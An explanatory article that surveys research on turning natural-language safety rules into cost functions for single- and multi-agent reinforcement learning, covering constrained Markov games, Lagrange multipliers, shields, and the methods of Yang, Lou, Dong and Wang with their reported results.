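# Safety constraints in natural language for multi-agent reinforcement learning

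## From a written rule to something a learning agent can obey

Natural-language safety constraints are rules that people write as ordinary sentences to limit what learning machines may do. Examples include "Do not pass through the lava", from a simulated grid world, and the much harder "Keep in the left lane unless overtaking", from British roads. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, such a sentence has no effect by itself, because training algorithms work with numbers and programs that check behaviour work with formal statements. A person or a model has to convert the sentence into one of these forms, and research on the subject is largely about that conversion.

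In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (the learned rule by which it chooses its action from what it observes) to increase the total reward. When several agents learn together, every agent that improves also changes the environment in which its teammates are learning. Single-agent algorithms work poorly under these conditions, as Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) explain in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The usual remedy is to train the agents centrally, using information about the whole environment and everyone's actions, and then have each agent act alone on what it can observe.

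### The constrained Markov game

Reward alone does not ensure safety. Delivery robots rewarded for speed will take unsafe shortcuts if there is no penalty for doing so. The standard model for adding limits is the constrained Markov game, which *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) used to formulate safe learning for teams.

In a team of five cars on a motorway, the cars are the agents, and the state s records their positions and speeds. At each time step t, every car picks an action according to its own policy, and the five actions form the joint action a. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The team receives one reward R(s, a), for example for travelling quickly. A cost function C(s, a) is positive when a car breaks the rule and zero otherwise. The budget d limits the team's total cost, and a discount factor γ,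 slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less.

Write π for the joint policy, meaning all the agents' policies taken together. Its expected discounted reward J and expected discounted cost K are

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

K(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where E averages over chance in the environment and in the agents' choices. The task is to find the π that makes J(π) as large as possible subject to K(π) ≤ d.

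The designer chooses whether to assign costs to individual agents or to the whole team. Gu and colleagues give each agent its own cost functions and limits, and each cost depends on the state and that agent's own action. Teammates' actions still affect an agent's later costs because they shape the next state. For example, a car that runs a red light may endanger nobody immediately but disrupt traffic in a way that causes an accident later. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) uses a single cost for the whole team, which suits robots carrying one rigid load together, since a collision between the load and an obstacle is hard to attribute to any one robot.

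### The multiplier, with numbers

Learning algorithms are built to maximise one number, so a common approach folds the budget into the objective. It uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight on cost that never goes below zero:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (K(π) − d)

After each round k of training, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the budget and moves the weight by a step of size η:

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η (K(πₖ) − d))

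λ rises when cost is above the budget and falls when cost is below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) usefully describes λ as a learned price of violation.

Suppose the budget is 10, the step size is 0.05, and the team can choose between only two policies. The fast policy has a reward of 100 and a cost of 30. The careful policy has a reward of 80 and a cost of 8. Under the objective above, the fast policy scores 100 − 20λ and the careful one scores 80 + 2λ.

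| Round | λ | Fast policy scores | Careful policy scores | Winner | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 80 | fast | 30 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 80 | 82 | careful | 8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 82 | 81.8 | fast | 30 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 62 | 83.8 | careful | 8 | 1.8 |

From round 4, the careful policy wins ten times in a row while λ falls back to 0.9. Then the fast policy wins once, λ rises to 1.9, and the cycle repeats.

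Real policies are neural networks that change by small amounts, so the swings are usually less extreme than this, but they do happen. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes them to the multiplier responding late to quick changes in the policy's safety behaviour. In one experiment from *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), several agents shared control of a simulated running robot under a cost limit of 25. Their cost exceeded the limit after 100,000 interactions with the environment and again after 800,000. Tuning η does not solve the problem, because a multiplier that adjusts too slowly leaves the policy in violation for longer, while one that adjusts too strongly makes it overly cautious.

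A simpler alternative to the multiplier is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. According to Du, Gou and Cai (2025), in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, most multi-agent work treats safety this way, but even the best policy for the combined reward may not satisfy the constraint. In the example, the fast policy remains the best under any fixed weight below about 0.91, despite using three times the budget. The designer would have to know that threshold in advance, and it depends on rewards and costs that nobody has measured before training. A multiplier finds the right region by itself, even if it then oscillates around it.

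Two algorithms recur in experiments on language constraints, MAPPO and HAPPO. MAPPO, tested by Yu, Velu and colleagues in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021), extends PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a single-agent method that keeps each policy update small. During training only, MAPPO gives global information to the network that estimates future reward. Its agents usually share one set of policy parameters. HAPPO, introduced by Zhong and colleagues, gives each agent its own policy and updates the agents one at a time in random order, so that each update accounts for the ones before it. Neither algorithm accounts for constraint costs unless a multiplier is added to penalise them.

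### Where the cost function comes from

Everything so far assumes that somebody has supplied C. That is easy for some rules, such as assigning a cost of 1 whenever an agent stands on a lava cell. Traffic rules are harder. To score "keep left unless overtaking", a programmer must decide when overtaking begins and ends, including whether a car may stay out between two lorries 200 metres apart, and what to do in a queue where the left lane is moving faster. The rule must also be mirrored for countries that drive on the right. Wang, Fang and colleagues use this rule and "yield to vehicles merging from the right" as examples in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (AAAI 2026 version). Such rules depend on context, their wording differs between jurisdictions, and they change. They argue that writing and maintaining a separate cost function for every variant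 soon becomes infeasible and error-prone.

That complaint is fair for large rulebooks that change often, but weaker for a warehouse with six rules that have not changed in years. There is a strong case for keeping hand-written cost functions wherever they are practical to write. Such a function is a short program that always returns the same number for the same state and joint action. An engineer can read it, find the exact line that decides when overtaking ends, and object to that line. A rule written as a sentence offers none of this. When a language model interprets the sentence, it resolves the ambiguities one situation at a time, without anyone reviewing its choices.

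Some experimental evidence supports this caution. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same title, compared agents that learned from language with "oracle" agents that had access to the ground-truth cost, a count of violations from a check that the environment's designers wrote by hand. Most of the language-trained agents did about as well as the oracle agents or slightly worse, and occasionally they did better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cost predictor may have failed to flag some risky but high-reward moves, such as steering close to a hazard.

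### When the agents get only a sentence

Wang and colleagues give the problem a formal shape, the language-constrained Markov game. It keeps the agents, states, actions, reward and budget of the ordinary game and takes away the given cost function. In its place stand a set of sentences 𝓛, a space of non-negative cost functions 𝓒, and a mapping

P꜀ : 𝓛 → 𝓒

from the one to the other. At the start of each episode the environment supplies a sentence l from 𝓛. The mapping turns it into a cost function Cˡ, and the agents must then keep the expected discounted value of Cˡ within d. Nobody hands over P꜀. Building it is the research problem, and their own method, SMALL, builds it from language models.

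Under this definition, any result about K(π) ≤ d concerns the cost that the mapping produced. If P꜀ turns "avoid the blue circles" into a cost for touching green cubes, agents can satisfy the constraint while driving through blue circles. The budget d also becomes harder to interpret. In the 2024 preprint, Cˡ took only the values 0 and 1, so d was a permitted number of violations, discounting aside. The later version allows any non-negative number, so a budget of 10 might mean ten serious breaches or forty mild ones, depending on how the mapping scales its output. The written rule rarely indicates how much violation its author would tolerate.

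A written rule can fail to produce the intended behaviour in three ways. The system may misunderstand the sentence, for instance by dropping "unless overtaking" and penalising every car outside the left lane. It may parse the sentence correctly but fail at grounding, the work of tying words to quantities it can measure, for instance by defining "overtaking" as "moving faster than 25 metres per second". Or it may get both right and the agents may still break the rule, because the reward for speed outweighs the penalty or because training stopped too early. A violation count at the end of training does not distinguish these failures. If only that count is reported, readers cannot tell whether the method needs a better language model, better sensors and definitions, or a better learning algorithm.

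### Penalties, blocks, and how often a rule may break

A Lagrange multiplier discourages violations but does not prevent them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that penalties in general do not guarantee that the action an agent has learned to consider best is safe, even after training. The alternative is to block unsafe actions. A shield, for example, checks proposed actions against a formal rule and replaces those that would break it. To use a shield, someone must first write the rule formally and build a model of the environment to check it against.

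One system can use both multipliers and blocks. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) studies a mobile phone network in which base stations have energy budgets and users have a limited number of handovers between stations. During training, multipliers penalise overspending, and the blocks are deliberately left off so that the agents can learn from violations. In operation, the blocks are turned on, and a station without enough energy for another step must go inactive. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) uses blocks in both training and testing. An agent that has used up its budget can only do nothing, so it cannot overspend. Under a soft penalty on the same budget, the agent spends too much or too little depending on λ.

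The constrained Markov game limits only the average cost, so a team can satisfy the constraint while exceeding the limit in individual rounds. Over one full cycle of the numerical example, ten careful rounds and one fast one have a total cost of 110, or exactly 10 per round. The team meets the limit on average, although its cost is three times the limit every eleventh round. That may be acceptable for energy use, but not for collisions. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, object to the standard framework for this reason and instead require the constraint to hold in every state the agents visit. Discounting loosens the constraint further. With γ at 0.99, a crash at step 100 counts for little more than a third of a crash at the start.

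In theory, setting d to zero turns the average budget into an absolute rule, because if costs are never negative and their expected sum is zero, violations have probability zero. This works less well in training. The measured cost can never be below the budget, so λ can rise but never fall, and the agents become steadily more cautious. Practical algorithms may cap λ, as *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* does, but a large enough reward can then outweigh the penalty. Rare violations may also be missing from the sampled episodes.

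An absolute rule raises a problem that Li and Azizan call feasibility. A car doing 120 kilometres an hour ten metres behind a stationary lorry has not yet hit anything, but no policy can prevent a collision. To never break a rule, agents must avoid every state from which a breach is unavoidable. The set of these states is larger than the set of breaches and harder to compute. With several agents, the set also depends on what the others will do.

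Researchers disagree about how to turn a written rule into a constraint on agents. Some think a model should predict the cost by comparing the rule with a description of the situation and estimating whether, and how badly, an agent is breaking it. Training then uses that estimate as a penalty. This method accepts almost any wording and needs no formal model of the environment, but it gives no guarantee, and its errors are spread over thousands of individual judgements. Others think the rule should first be translated into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, eventually or never happen, and then enforced by a shield or similar mechanism. People can read the formula before any agent acts, and enforcement can be strict. But if the formula is wrong, the mechanism strictly enforces the wrong rule, and somebody still has to define terms such as "overtaking" in rule 264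 of the UK Highway Code, on lane discipline. The two approaches can be combined. Zheng and colleagues start with a logical formula and use the margin by which the team breaks it as the cost in a Lagrangian objective.

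## Learning costs from sentences: the single-agent methods

Supporters of predicted costs start from the question of who can write a safety rule. Almost anyone can write "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water". Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, set that sentence beside its mathematical equivalent:

Σₜ 1[sₜ is lava] × 1[no earlier state was water] = 0

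Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so the sum is the number of steps the agent spends on lava without having visited the water. The owner of a household robot could give the robot the sentence, but few owners could write the sum, and fewer would notice a mistake in it.

A hand-written cost function also covers only what its programmer thought of. Suppose the rule is to stay away from anything that could damage the robot. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* that the programmer must then know every harmful object beforehand, and the function assigns no cost to touching one that the programmer missed. A language model that has learned from a great deal of text which things are dangerous might recognize the missed objects.

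In practice, every method described below still depends on hand-written knowledge of the environment, and a good way to compare the methods is by where they use it. Researchers developed them for single agents in small simulated worlds, and SMALL, the multi-agent method, reuses many of their techniques.

### A map of forbidden squares

Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding Safe Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Structured Language Constraints*, argued that reward functions take expertise to design and often need adjusting for each new task, whereas people find it fairly easy to put into words what an agent should not do. They trained agents on constraints in structured language, meaning sentences that follow a fixed pattern. A separate model, the constraint checker, learned from labelled examples to predict whether an agent had broken the constraint, and a predicted violation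 reduced the agent's reward. The agents learned to solve their tasks while following the constraints and could transfer these skills to other tasks.

Lou and colleagues note that training the checker required ground-truth cost labels. This was the weak point, because someone first had to write the check that the model was meant to make unnecessary. Yang and colleagues also object to subtracting violations from the reward, because it brings back the problem of choosing a fixed weight, and a large penalty can destabilise training or produce an agent that does not move.

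Yang and colleagues replaced the checker's yes-or-no output with a map. Their constraint interpreter takes in the sentence and the part of the world that the agent can see. An LSTM, a neural network that reads text in order and carries information forward, turns the sentence into a vector. Further layers combine this vector with the agent's view to produce a mask, a grid of zeros and ones in which a one marks a square holding something forbidden. Another part of the interpreter uses the sentence to estimate how many violations are allowed. Under one rule, for example, the agent has special shoes for walking on lava but can use them only five times. The correct output is a mask with ones on the lava squares and a budget of 5. The interpreter can get the budget d from the sentence only because the people who wrote these sentences had a number in mind.

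A second network, the policy network, receives the agent's view, the mask, the budget and a running tally of predicted violations against that budget, and outputs an action. Because the two networks are separate, the interpreter can stay unchanged when the agent moves to a new task. The design also allows several rules at once, because their masks can be added together.

Yang and colleagues built HAZARD-WORLD because no benchmark existed for agents that obey written constraints. In its grid version, the agent moves around a 13-by-13 board, sees a 7-by-7 area and collects a ball, a box and a key worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The possible hazards are lava, water and grass, and the written constraint determines which matter in a given episode. In the robot version, a simulated robot drives to a goal among obstacles, some of them moving, and perceives its surroundings as a list of 109 numbers.

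| Constraint type | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Budgetary | How often the agent may enter certain states | The special shoes, good for five steps on lava |
| Relational | How close the agent may come to something | "Water will hurt you if you are two steps or less from them." |
| Sequential | What the agent may do after an earlier event | "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." |

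Crowd workers wrote the sentences. Each worker saw a picture of the environment, learned which object to avoid and the budget, distance or triggering event, and then wrote the rule in their own words. After cleaning, 984 sentences remained for the grid and 2,381 for the robot. Their wording varies much more than a fixed pattern would allow, but every sentence expresses one of three kinds of rule about a handful of objects.

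Training runs in two stages. In the first, an agent moves at random while the interpreter learns to reproduce the correct mask and budget for each observation, which the environment's cost specification supplies. In the second, the policy network learns from costs supplied by the trained interpreter. Yang and colleagues kept the stages separate because a policy trained alongside a half-trained interpreter optimises against wrong masks, a problem they saw in their experiments. On the grid, they used projection-based constrained policy optimisation instead of a Lagrange multiplier. This algorithm first changes the policy to increase reward, then moves it back to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint.

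Only the second stage of this method works without a ground-truth cost, although Lou and colleagues later described the method as needing none. The interpreter's training targets come from the hand-written cost specification, and Yang and colleagues list training without such labels as future work.

The test used new maps, sentences from the held-out 20%, and different rewards. On the grid, for example, the key's value changed from 3 points to −3. The agent could adjust its policy to the new rewards but received no penalty signal for violations, so it had to rely on what the interpreter had learned. The main baseline was a single network that processed the sentence and the observation together and, on the grid, used the same constrained training algorithm. It had more violations and in most cases did not learn to collect the rewards either. Across the benchmark, Yang and colleagues report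 up to 11 times the reward of existing approaches and violations lower by a factor of up to 1.8.

Those factors need careful interpretation because "up to" gives only the best case, and the violation score can be very small, since it counts only violations beyond the budget. In one experiment, removing the mask raised that score by 67%, but the full model's score was already close to zero. A policy can also score low without learning to follow the constraints. In the robot version, a policy that chose actions at random had few violations because random forces on the wheels barely moved the robot. The comparison with the single network is better evidence because the separate interpreter improved both reward and safety. Yang and colleagues still judged the benchmark far from solved, especially where rules were complex or the agent had to plan ahead.

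### Comparing the rule with a description of the scene

A mask suits a grid world, where somebody can label each square. Lou and colleagues replaced both the masks and the LSTM with pretrained language models. Their method predicts a cost in four steps.

1. GPT-3.5 rewrites the user's sentence in a condensed form that names what the agent must not do.
2. A small language model, the sentence encoder, converts the condensed rule into an embedding, a vector that represents a text, placed so that texts of similar meaning lie close together.
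3. A descriptor, a hand-written program with fixed templates, converts the agent's numeric observation into a short text, and the same encoder embeds that text.
4. If the two embeddings are similar enough, the predicted cost is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. With h꜀ for the embedding of the rule and hₒ for the embedding of the observation,

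cos(h꜀, hₒ) = (h꜀ · hₒ) / (‖h꜀‖ ‖hₒ‖)

and the predicted cost is 1 when this exceeds a threshold T. The cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of components, but two are enough to see how the test works. Say the rule about lava has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the description "the agent is on lava" has (1, 0), and "the agent is on grass" has (−0.28, 0.96). All three vectors have length 1, so each cosine is just the sum of the products: 0.8 for lava and about 0.35 for grass. With T at 0.4, the lava step costs 1 and the grass step costs nothing. With T at 0.3, the grass step would be a false alarm.

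Lou and colleagues set the threshold to 0.4 in the grid version of HAZARD-WORLD and to 0.55 in SafetyGoal, a task in which a robot drives to a target among hazards. The threshold therefore does not carry over between environments. Someone has to choose it for each one, which seems hard to do well without at least a few cases where the right answer is known.

This test treats similarity between a rule and a description of the agent's situation as evidence that the agent has broken the rule. That makes sense for "avoid the lava", because a description that mentions lava probably describes an agent in trouble. It makes much less sense for "keep in the left lane", because the description most similar to that rule is of a car keeping left. The condensing step could help by turning the requirement into a prohibition, such as "driving in the right lane", but it would still have to preserve exceptions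 like "unless overtaking", and a single similarity score would have to reflect them. The experiments do not test requirements or exceptions, since in both environments each sentence was an instruction to avoid one kind of hazard.

#### Contrastive fine-tuning

Off the shelf, the encoder may place "avoid lava" and "avoid water" close together, as both are short warnings about terrain. Lou and colleagues pushed such rules apart by contrastive fine-tuning, which adjusts an encoder using pairs of texts labelled as alike or different. For n pairs of condensed rules, the quantity to minimise is

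(1/n) Σᵢ ½ (Yᵢ − cos(h₁ᵢ, h₂ᵢ))²

where h₁ᵢ and h₂ᵢ are the embeddings of the two rules in pair i. The label Yᵢ is 1 if both rules forbid the same thing and 0 if they do not. A pair labelled 0 with a cosine of 0.7 adds a large error, and training reduces it by turning the two vectors away from each other.

They then measured precision, the share of predicted violations that were real, and recall, the share of real violations that the method caught. F1 combines the two. The last two columns show what the percentages would mean for every 100 real violations.

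| Encoder | Precision | Recall | F1 | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With contrastive fine-tuning | 89.8% | 98.0% | 93.7% | 2 | 11 |
| Without | 87.4% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 13 | 12 |

Almost all the benefit comes from fewer missed violations, the errors that matter most for safety, while false alarms hardly change. But the figures come from one grid layout, and each task had only 20 constraints, which make 190 pairs. Fine-tuning drew 128 random pairs ten times, so if it drew them from the task's own constraints, the encoder almost certainly saw every pair. In that case the 98.0% was measured on rules the encoder had already seen, and it could do worse on unfamiliar sentences. Yang and colleagues used older networks but did test on sentences they had kept out of training.

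#### What each language model contributes

On a layout almost entirely covered in lava, with a single winding safe path, agents broke the rule 3.2 times per episode with the condensing step and 6.8 times without it, for similar rewards. People pad their rules with explanations and asides, which change the embedding.

When an LSTM replaced the sentence encoder, cost prediction became so poor that training collapsed. Yet an agent that used the LSTM only to read the rule, and received ground-truth costs, did very well. Telling rules apart is evidently much easier than judging whether one has been broken. Unlike the cost predictor, an agent with reliable penalties can learn by trial and error what each sentence requires, even from a crude representation of the text.

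Lou and colleagues also tried giving a large language model the rule and the description and asking it whether the agent had broken the rule. GPT-3.5 did worst of all the variants on reward, violations and cost prediction. GPT-4 caught far more violations, and agents trained on its answers became reasonably safe, though they still did worse than agents trained with the embedding method. Both models are long out of date, so this comparison is weak evidence of how a current model would do. The embedding method would still have a practical advantage, because comparing two vectors takes much less compute than querying a large model at every step of training.

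Lou and colleagues trained the agents using PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, replacing the ground-truth cost with the predicted one. Across two grid layouts and three levels of SafetyGoal with 8, 16 and 24 hazards, the policies were about as safe as those trained on ground-truth costs. Some were safer, possibly because false alarms made the agents more cautious. On one layout, the constrained agents earned more reward than an agent that ignored the rules. They had learned to collect everything quickly because shorter episodes leave less time for violations, and this also increased their reward because rewards in this environment shrink with time.

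So the method needs no hand-written violation check, which is an advance on the constraint interpreter. It does need a descriptor, which determines what information about the scene the language model receives. If the descriptor's templates never mention distance, the method can't enforce rules about distance. Someone also has to label which rules mean the same thing, though that takes far less effort than labelling violations.

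The predictor looks at one moment and has no memory, so it cannot count five steps on lava or register that the agent walked on grass earlier. The constraint interpreter had handled budgets and sequences, at least in simple forms. Lou and colleagues gave these up to accept much freer language, and returned to rules about a single forbidden thing.

### Rules about whole histories

"Don't drive after drinking" forbids driving only if the agent drank first. To judge whether an agent has broken this rule, a model needs its trajectory, meaning the sequence of observations and actions so far. The cost function of a constrained Markov game takes only the current state and joint action, so it can't enforce the rule unless the state records the drinking. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the cost depend on the history as well. Its system, TTCT (Trajectory-level Textual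 Constraints Translator), is meant to cover every kind of rule with one model, whereas Yang and colleagues needed an extra component for sequences.

They wrote more than 200 constraints in four categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantitative | "Do not cross lava more than five times." |
| Sequential | "After walking past lava, don't go back to the water." |
| Relational | "Maintain a safe distance of 0.25 from the hazard." |
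| Mathematical | The agent has 20 health points, loses 3 on lava and 2 on grass, and must not die |

The mathematical rules are the hardest because they never state what to avoid. An agent with 20 points can survive six steps on lava but not a seventh, and stepping on grass changes the calculation. In some versions, water restores a point.

#### Aligning trajectories with texts

The training data come from an agent moving at random. A descriptor analyses each trajectory and fills in templates to produce pairs of a trajectory and a rule that the trajectory breaks. A transformer reads the trajectory in order and embeds the history up to each step, while BERT, a pre-trained language model, embeds the rule. Training then raises the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of the others. One trajectory can break several rules. For example, an agent that steps in water and then on lava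 breaks both "Do not touch lava" and "After stepping on water, do not touch lava". The training loss therefore allows several rules to match the same trajectory.

A further loss term compares histories within each trajectory. Because the violation happens at the last step, the term encourages the embedding of the full history to lie close to the rule and those of all shorter histories to lie further away. Without it, a trajectory about to break a rule might have an embedding much like that of one that already has.

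This makes cosine similarity a better-founded test than it was for Lou and colleagues, whose encoder learned which rules resemble each other but was never shown what a violation looks like. In TTCT, high similarity indicates a violation because the training data define it that way. The drawback is that TTCT needs labelled violations again. They come from a descriptor that has to recognise from a raw trajectory that an agent has broken a rule about health points, and writing that descriptor means specifying most of what a cost function would contain.

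Dong and colleagues report that TTCT detected violations with 98% accuracy, 98.2% recall and 80.8% precision, so about one alarm in five was false. They split the data by pairs of trajectory and rule, so a rule in the test set could also appear in training with other trajectories. The results show that TTCT recognises new ways of breaking familiar rules, but they are weaker evidence that it recognises violations of new rules.

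#### Spreading one late cost over earlier actions

Even with a perfect detector, the agent would have little to learn from. Under the rule about five lava crossings, the first five have zero cost, and the sixth has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. From that single cost, the agent has to work out that the earlier crossings brought it closer to the limit. TTCT tries to give the agent feedback earlier in the episode.

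One small network reads the rule's embedding and outputs a total Ĉ between 0 and 1, meant to reflect how easily agents break rules of this sort. Another outputs a cost ĉₜ for each step before the violation, based on the history up to that step, its similarity to the rule and the rule itself. Training makes the two agree by minimising

( Σₜ ĉₜ − Ĉ )²

where the sum runs over all steps before the violation. While the agent learns, a step costs 1 if the similarity between the history and the rule reaches a threshold, and ĉₜ if it does not. The hints are small. Ĉ cannot exceed 1, so in a violating trajectory of 200 steps the earlier costs must average about 0.005 or less if the two networks agree.

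Both sides of that formula are predictions, so it doesn't measure how much a step really raised the risk. In principle, the two networks' predictions could match even if the division of the cost were meaningless. Dong and colleagues show three examples where the division looks sensible. Lava steps get a higher cost than grass steps when lava takes more health. Under a limit of eight lava steps, the eighth gets the highest cost before the violation. Under "After you touch lava, don't step on grass", the cost rises when the agent touches lava, before it has broken the constraint. Comparing agents trained with and without the hints gives better evidence than these few examples.

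The policy also needs a memory, because a rule such as "do not drive after drinking" depends on what the agent has already done. TTCT therefore passes the embedding of the history to the policy along with the rule. It keeps two copies of its encoders. One adapts during policy training, and the other stays frozen and predicts costs, so that training cannot lower the predicted cost by changing the network that predicts it.

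#### The fourfold reduction

Dong and colleagues used three algorithms to compare agents trained on TTCT's predicted costs with agents trained on a ground-truth cost of 1 at the moment of violation. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with a multiplier, CPPO-PID adds a controller that damps the multiplier's swings, and FOCOPS calculates an ideal constrained update, then fits the policy to it. The numbers are the share of episodes in which the agent broke its rule.

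| Task and algorithm | Ground-truth cost | TTCT without spreading | Full TTCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Full TTCT leads to fewer violations than the ground-truth cost in every row. The headline claim of a reduction of up to four times comes from the last row, where the TTCT agent was safe but earned almost no reward (0.02 on average), so it is weak evidence for the method. The row above is more convincing, with about a third of the violations at practically the same reward (0.36 against 0.35). In the other four rows, TTCT reduces violations by a factor of 1.2 to 2.2.

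The agents TTCT was compared with were also weak. In the robot task, plain PPO, which ignores constraints, broke the rule in 32% of episodes. Two of the three agents trained on ground-truth costs did worse than that, so they had learned almost nothing from their single late penalty. Spreading the cost over earlier steps clearly matters. Without it, TTCT was less safe in five of the six rows, and in the sixth it broke the rule slightly less often but lost half its reward. However, the experiments didn't include an agent trained on a ground-truth cost spread in the same way. They therefore show that frequent feedback helps an agent learn, but not whether a learned interpretation of the sentence is any better than a hand-written check.

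An agent that breaks its rule in 28% of episodes is not safe, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not eliminate violations. The method transfers to some extent. A TTCT model trained on the grid worked without adjustment in a new environment with a wall of lava, where agents had violation rates comparable to those of agents trained on ground-truth costs. Detection improves at first as trajectories get longer, then declines slightly. Dong and colleagues attribute the decline to the transformer's difficulty in capturing all of a long history.

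Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, extend the idea to agents built on language models. They argue that current alignment methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, rely on implicit preferences rather than stated rules, and so often cannot guarantee that a model will satisfy its constraints in situations unlike its training data.

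## Predicting costs for several agents: the SMALL method

SMALL (Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with natural Language constraints) extends cost prediction from one agent to several. Wang and colleagues released it as a preprint in May 2024 and published a revised version at AAAI, a major AI conference, in March 2026. Two of them, Ziyan Wang and Yali Du, had also worked on the single-agent method of Lou and colleagues, and SMALL keeps most of that method's parts. Its main addition, apart from the extra agents, is a second language model that decides whether an agent has broken the rule.

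Wang and colleagues prefer sentences to hand-written cost functions for the same reasons as the single-agent researchers. They add that the problem is harder with several agents, because each must follow the sentence while cooperating with teammates that are also learning to follow it. With SMALL, a user could change the rule by changing only the sentence.

### How SMALL turns a sentence into a penalty

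At the start of each episode, the environment supplies a sentence and a large language model condenses it. In the preprint, this model is GPT-3.5. In the AAAI version, the prompt also contains templates describing what the agents can observe and do, along with a few examples of long rules and their short forms. In one illustration, a user asks the agents to reach their targets without colliding and to "avoid those circles", and the model condenses this into a rule to avoid the "Blue Hazard Zone". The user doesn't identify the circles as blue hazard zones, so that information has to come from what the designers wrote about the environment.

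The encoder BERT then turns the condensed rule into an embedding. Wang and colleagues first fine-tune BERT with a triplet loss, a training objective that compares three items at a time. *FaceNet* (2015) used it for face recognition, to place a photograph of one person closer to other photographs of that person than to photographs of anyone else. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) applied the same idea to sentences. For SMALL, each triplet consists of a rule l₁, a rule l₂ that forbids the same thing, and a rule l₃ that forbids something else. One triplet from the preprint is:

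- l₁: "Robots must steer clear of any blue circles in the area."
- l₂: "Avoid all objects that resemble blue circular shapes."
- l₃: "Be careful not to collide with other robots!"

With D for the distance between two embeddings and n for the number of triplets, training minimises

(1/n) Σₖ max(0, α + D(l₁ᵏ, l₂ᵏ) − D(l₁ᵏ, l₃ᵏ))

where α is a margin. Suppose α is 0.2, the two rules about circles are 0.3 apart, and the rule about collisions is 0.4 from the first. The loss is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1, so training pulls l₂ closer or pushes l₃ away. Once l₃ is at least 0.2 further away than l₂, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect. Lou and colleagues' loss is stricter, since it pulls every pair towards a similarity of exactly 1 or 0. (The preprint describes D as calculated using cosine similarity. Taken literally, that would push similar rules apart, and the AAAI version corrects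 it to a cosine-based distance.)

Over 95 rounds, the fine-tuning uses 30 triplets drawn at random from sentences that were not used to train the agents. This is very little data, and the choice of triplets probably matters. According to *FaceNet*, most possible triplets already satisfy the condition, and selecting hard ones is crucial. The triplet above looks easy because circles and robots have little in common. A hard one would contrast "lava is safe, avoid water" with "water is safe, avoid lava", which use the same words but require opposite behaviour.

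A descriptor turns each agent's observation into a short text, which the same encoder embeds. In the grid environment, an agent standing in water gets the description "Agent is on a water tile. Hazard detected!" The preprint gives four templates for the grid, covering safe tiles, hazard tiles, nearby hazards and nearby reward balls. An agent on lava also gets the words "Hazard detected!", even when the rule allows lava. The rules for this environment also forbid collisions, but no template mentions other agents, so a language model given only these descriptions cannot detect a collision.

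The second language model, the judge, receives the rule and one agent's description and is prompted to decide whether that agent has violated any of the constraints. Its answer sets a flag vᵢ to 1 for "Yes" or 0 for "No". SMALL repeats this for every agent at every time step. Like Lou and colleagues' predictor, the judge has no memory of earlier steps.

The predicted cost for agent i at time t is the flag multiplied by the similarity between the rule and the description:

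ĉᵢₜ = vᵢₜ × max(0, sim(rule, descriptionᵢₜ))

The AAAI version also passes the similarity through an unspecified increasing function, which this formula omits. Wang and colleagues explain that similarity indicates how relevant a situation is to the rule, while the flag determines whether the situation is a violation. This is a reasonable way to decide when to penalise, but a strange way to decide how much, because similarity depends on wording as well as on the situation. For example, the preprint includes the sentence "Do not walk where the sky sleeps", which figuratively forbids the blue hazards. Unless the condensing step decodes it, walking into a hazard will probably receive a lower cost under that sentence than under "avoid blue circles", even though the agent has done the same thing.

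Finally, SMALL trains the agents with MAPPO or HAPPO to maximise

J(π) − λ K̂(π), where K̂(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ ĉᵢₜ ]

K̂ is the expected discounted sum of predicted costs over all agents, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The policies also receive the rule's embedding as input, so one set of policies can behave differently under different rules.

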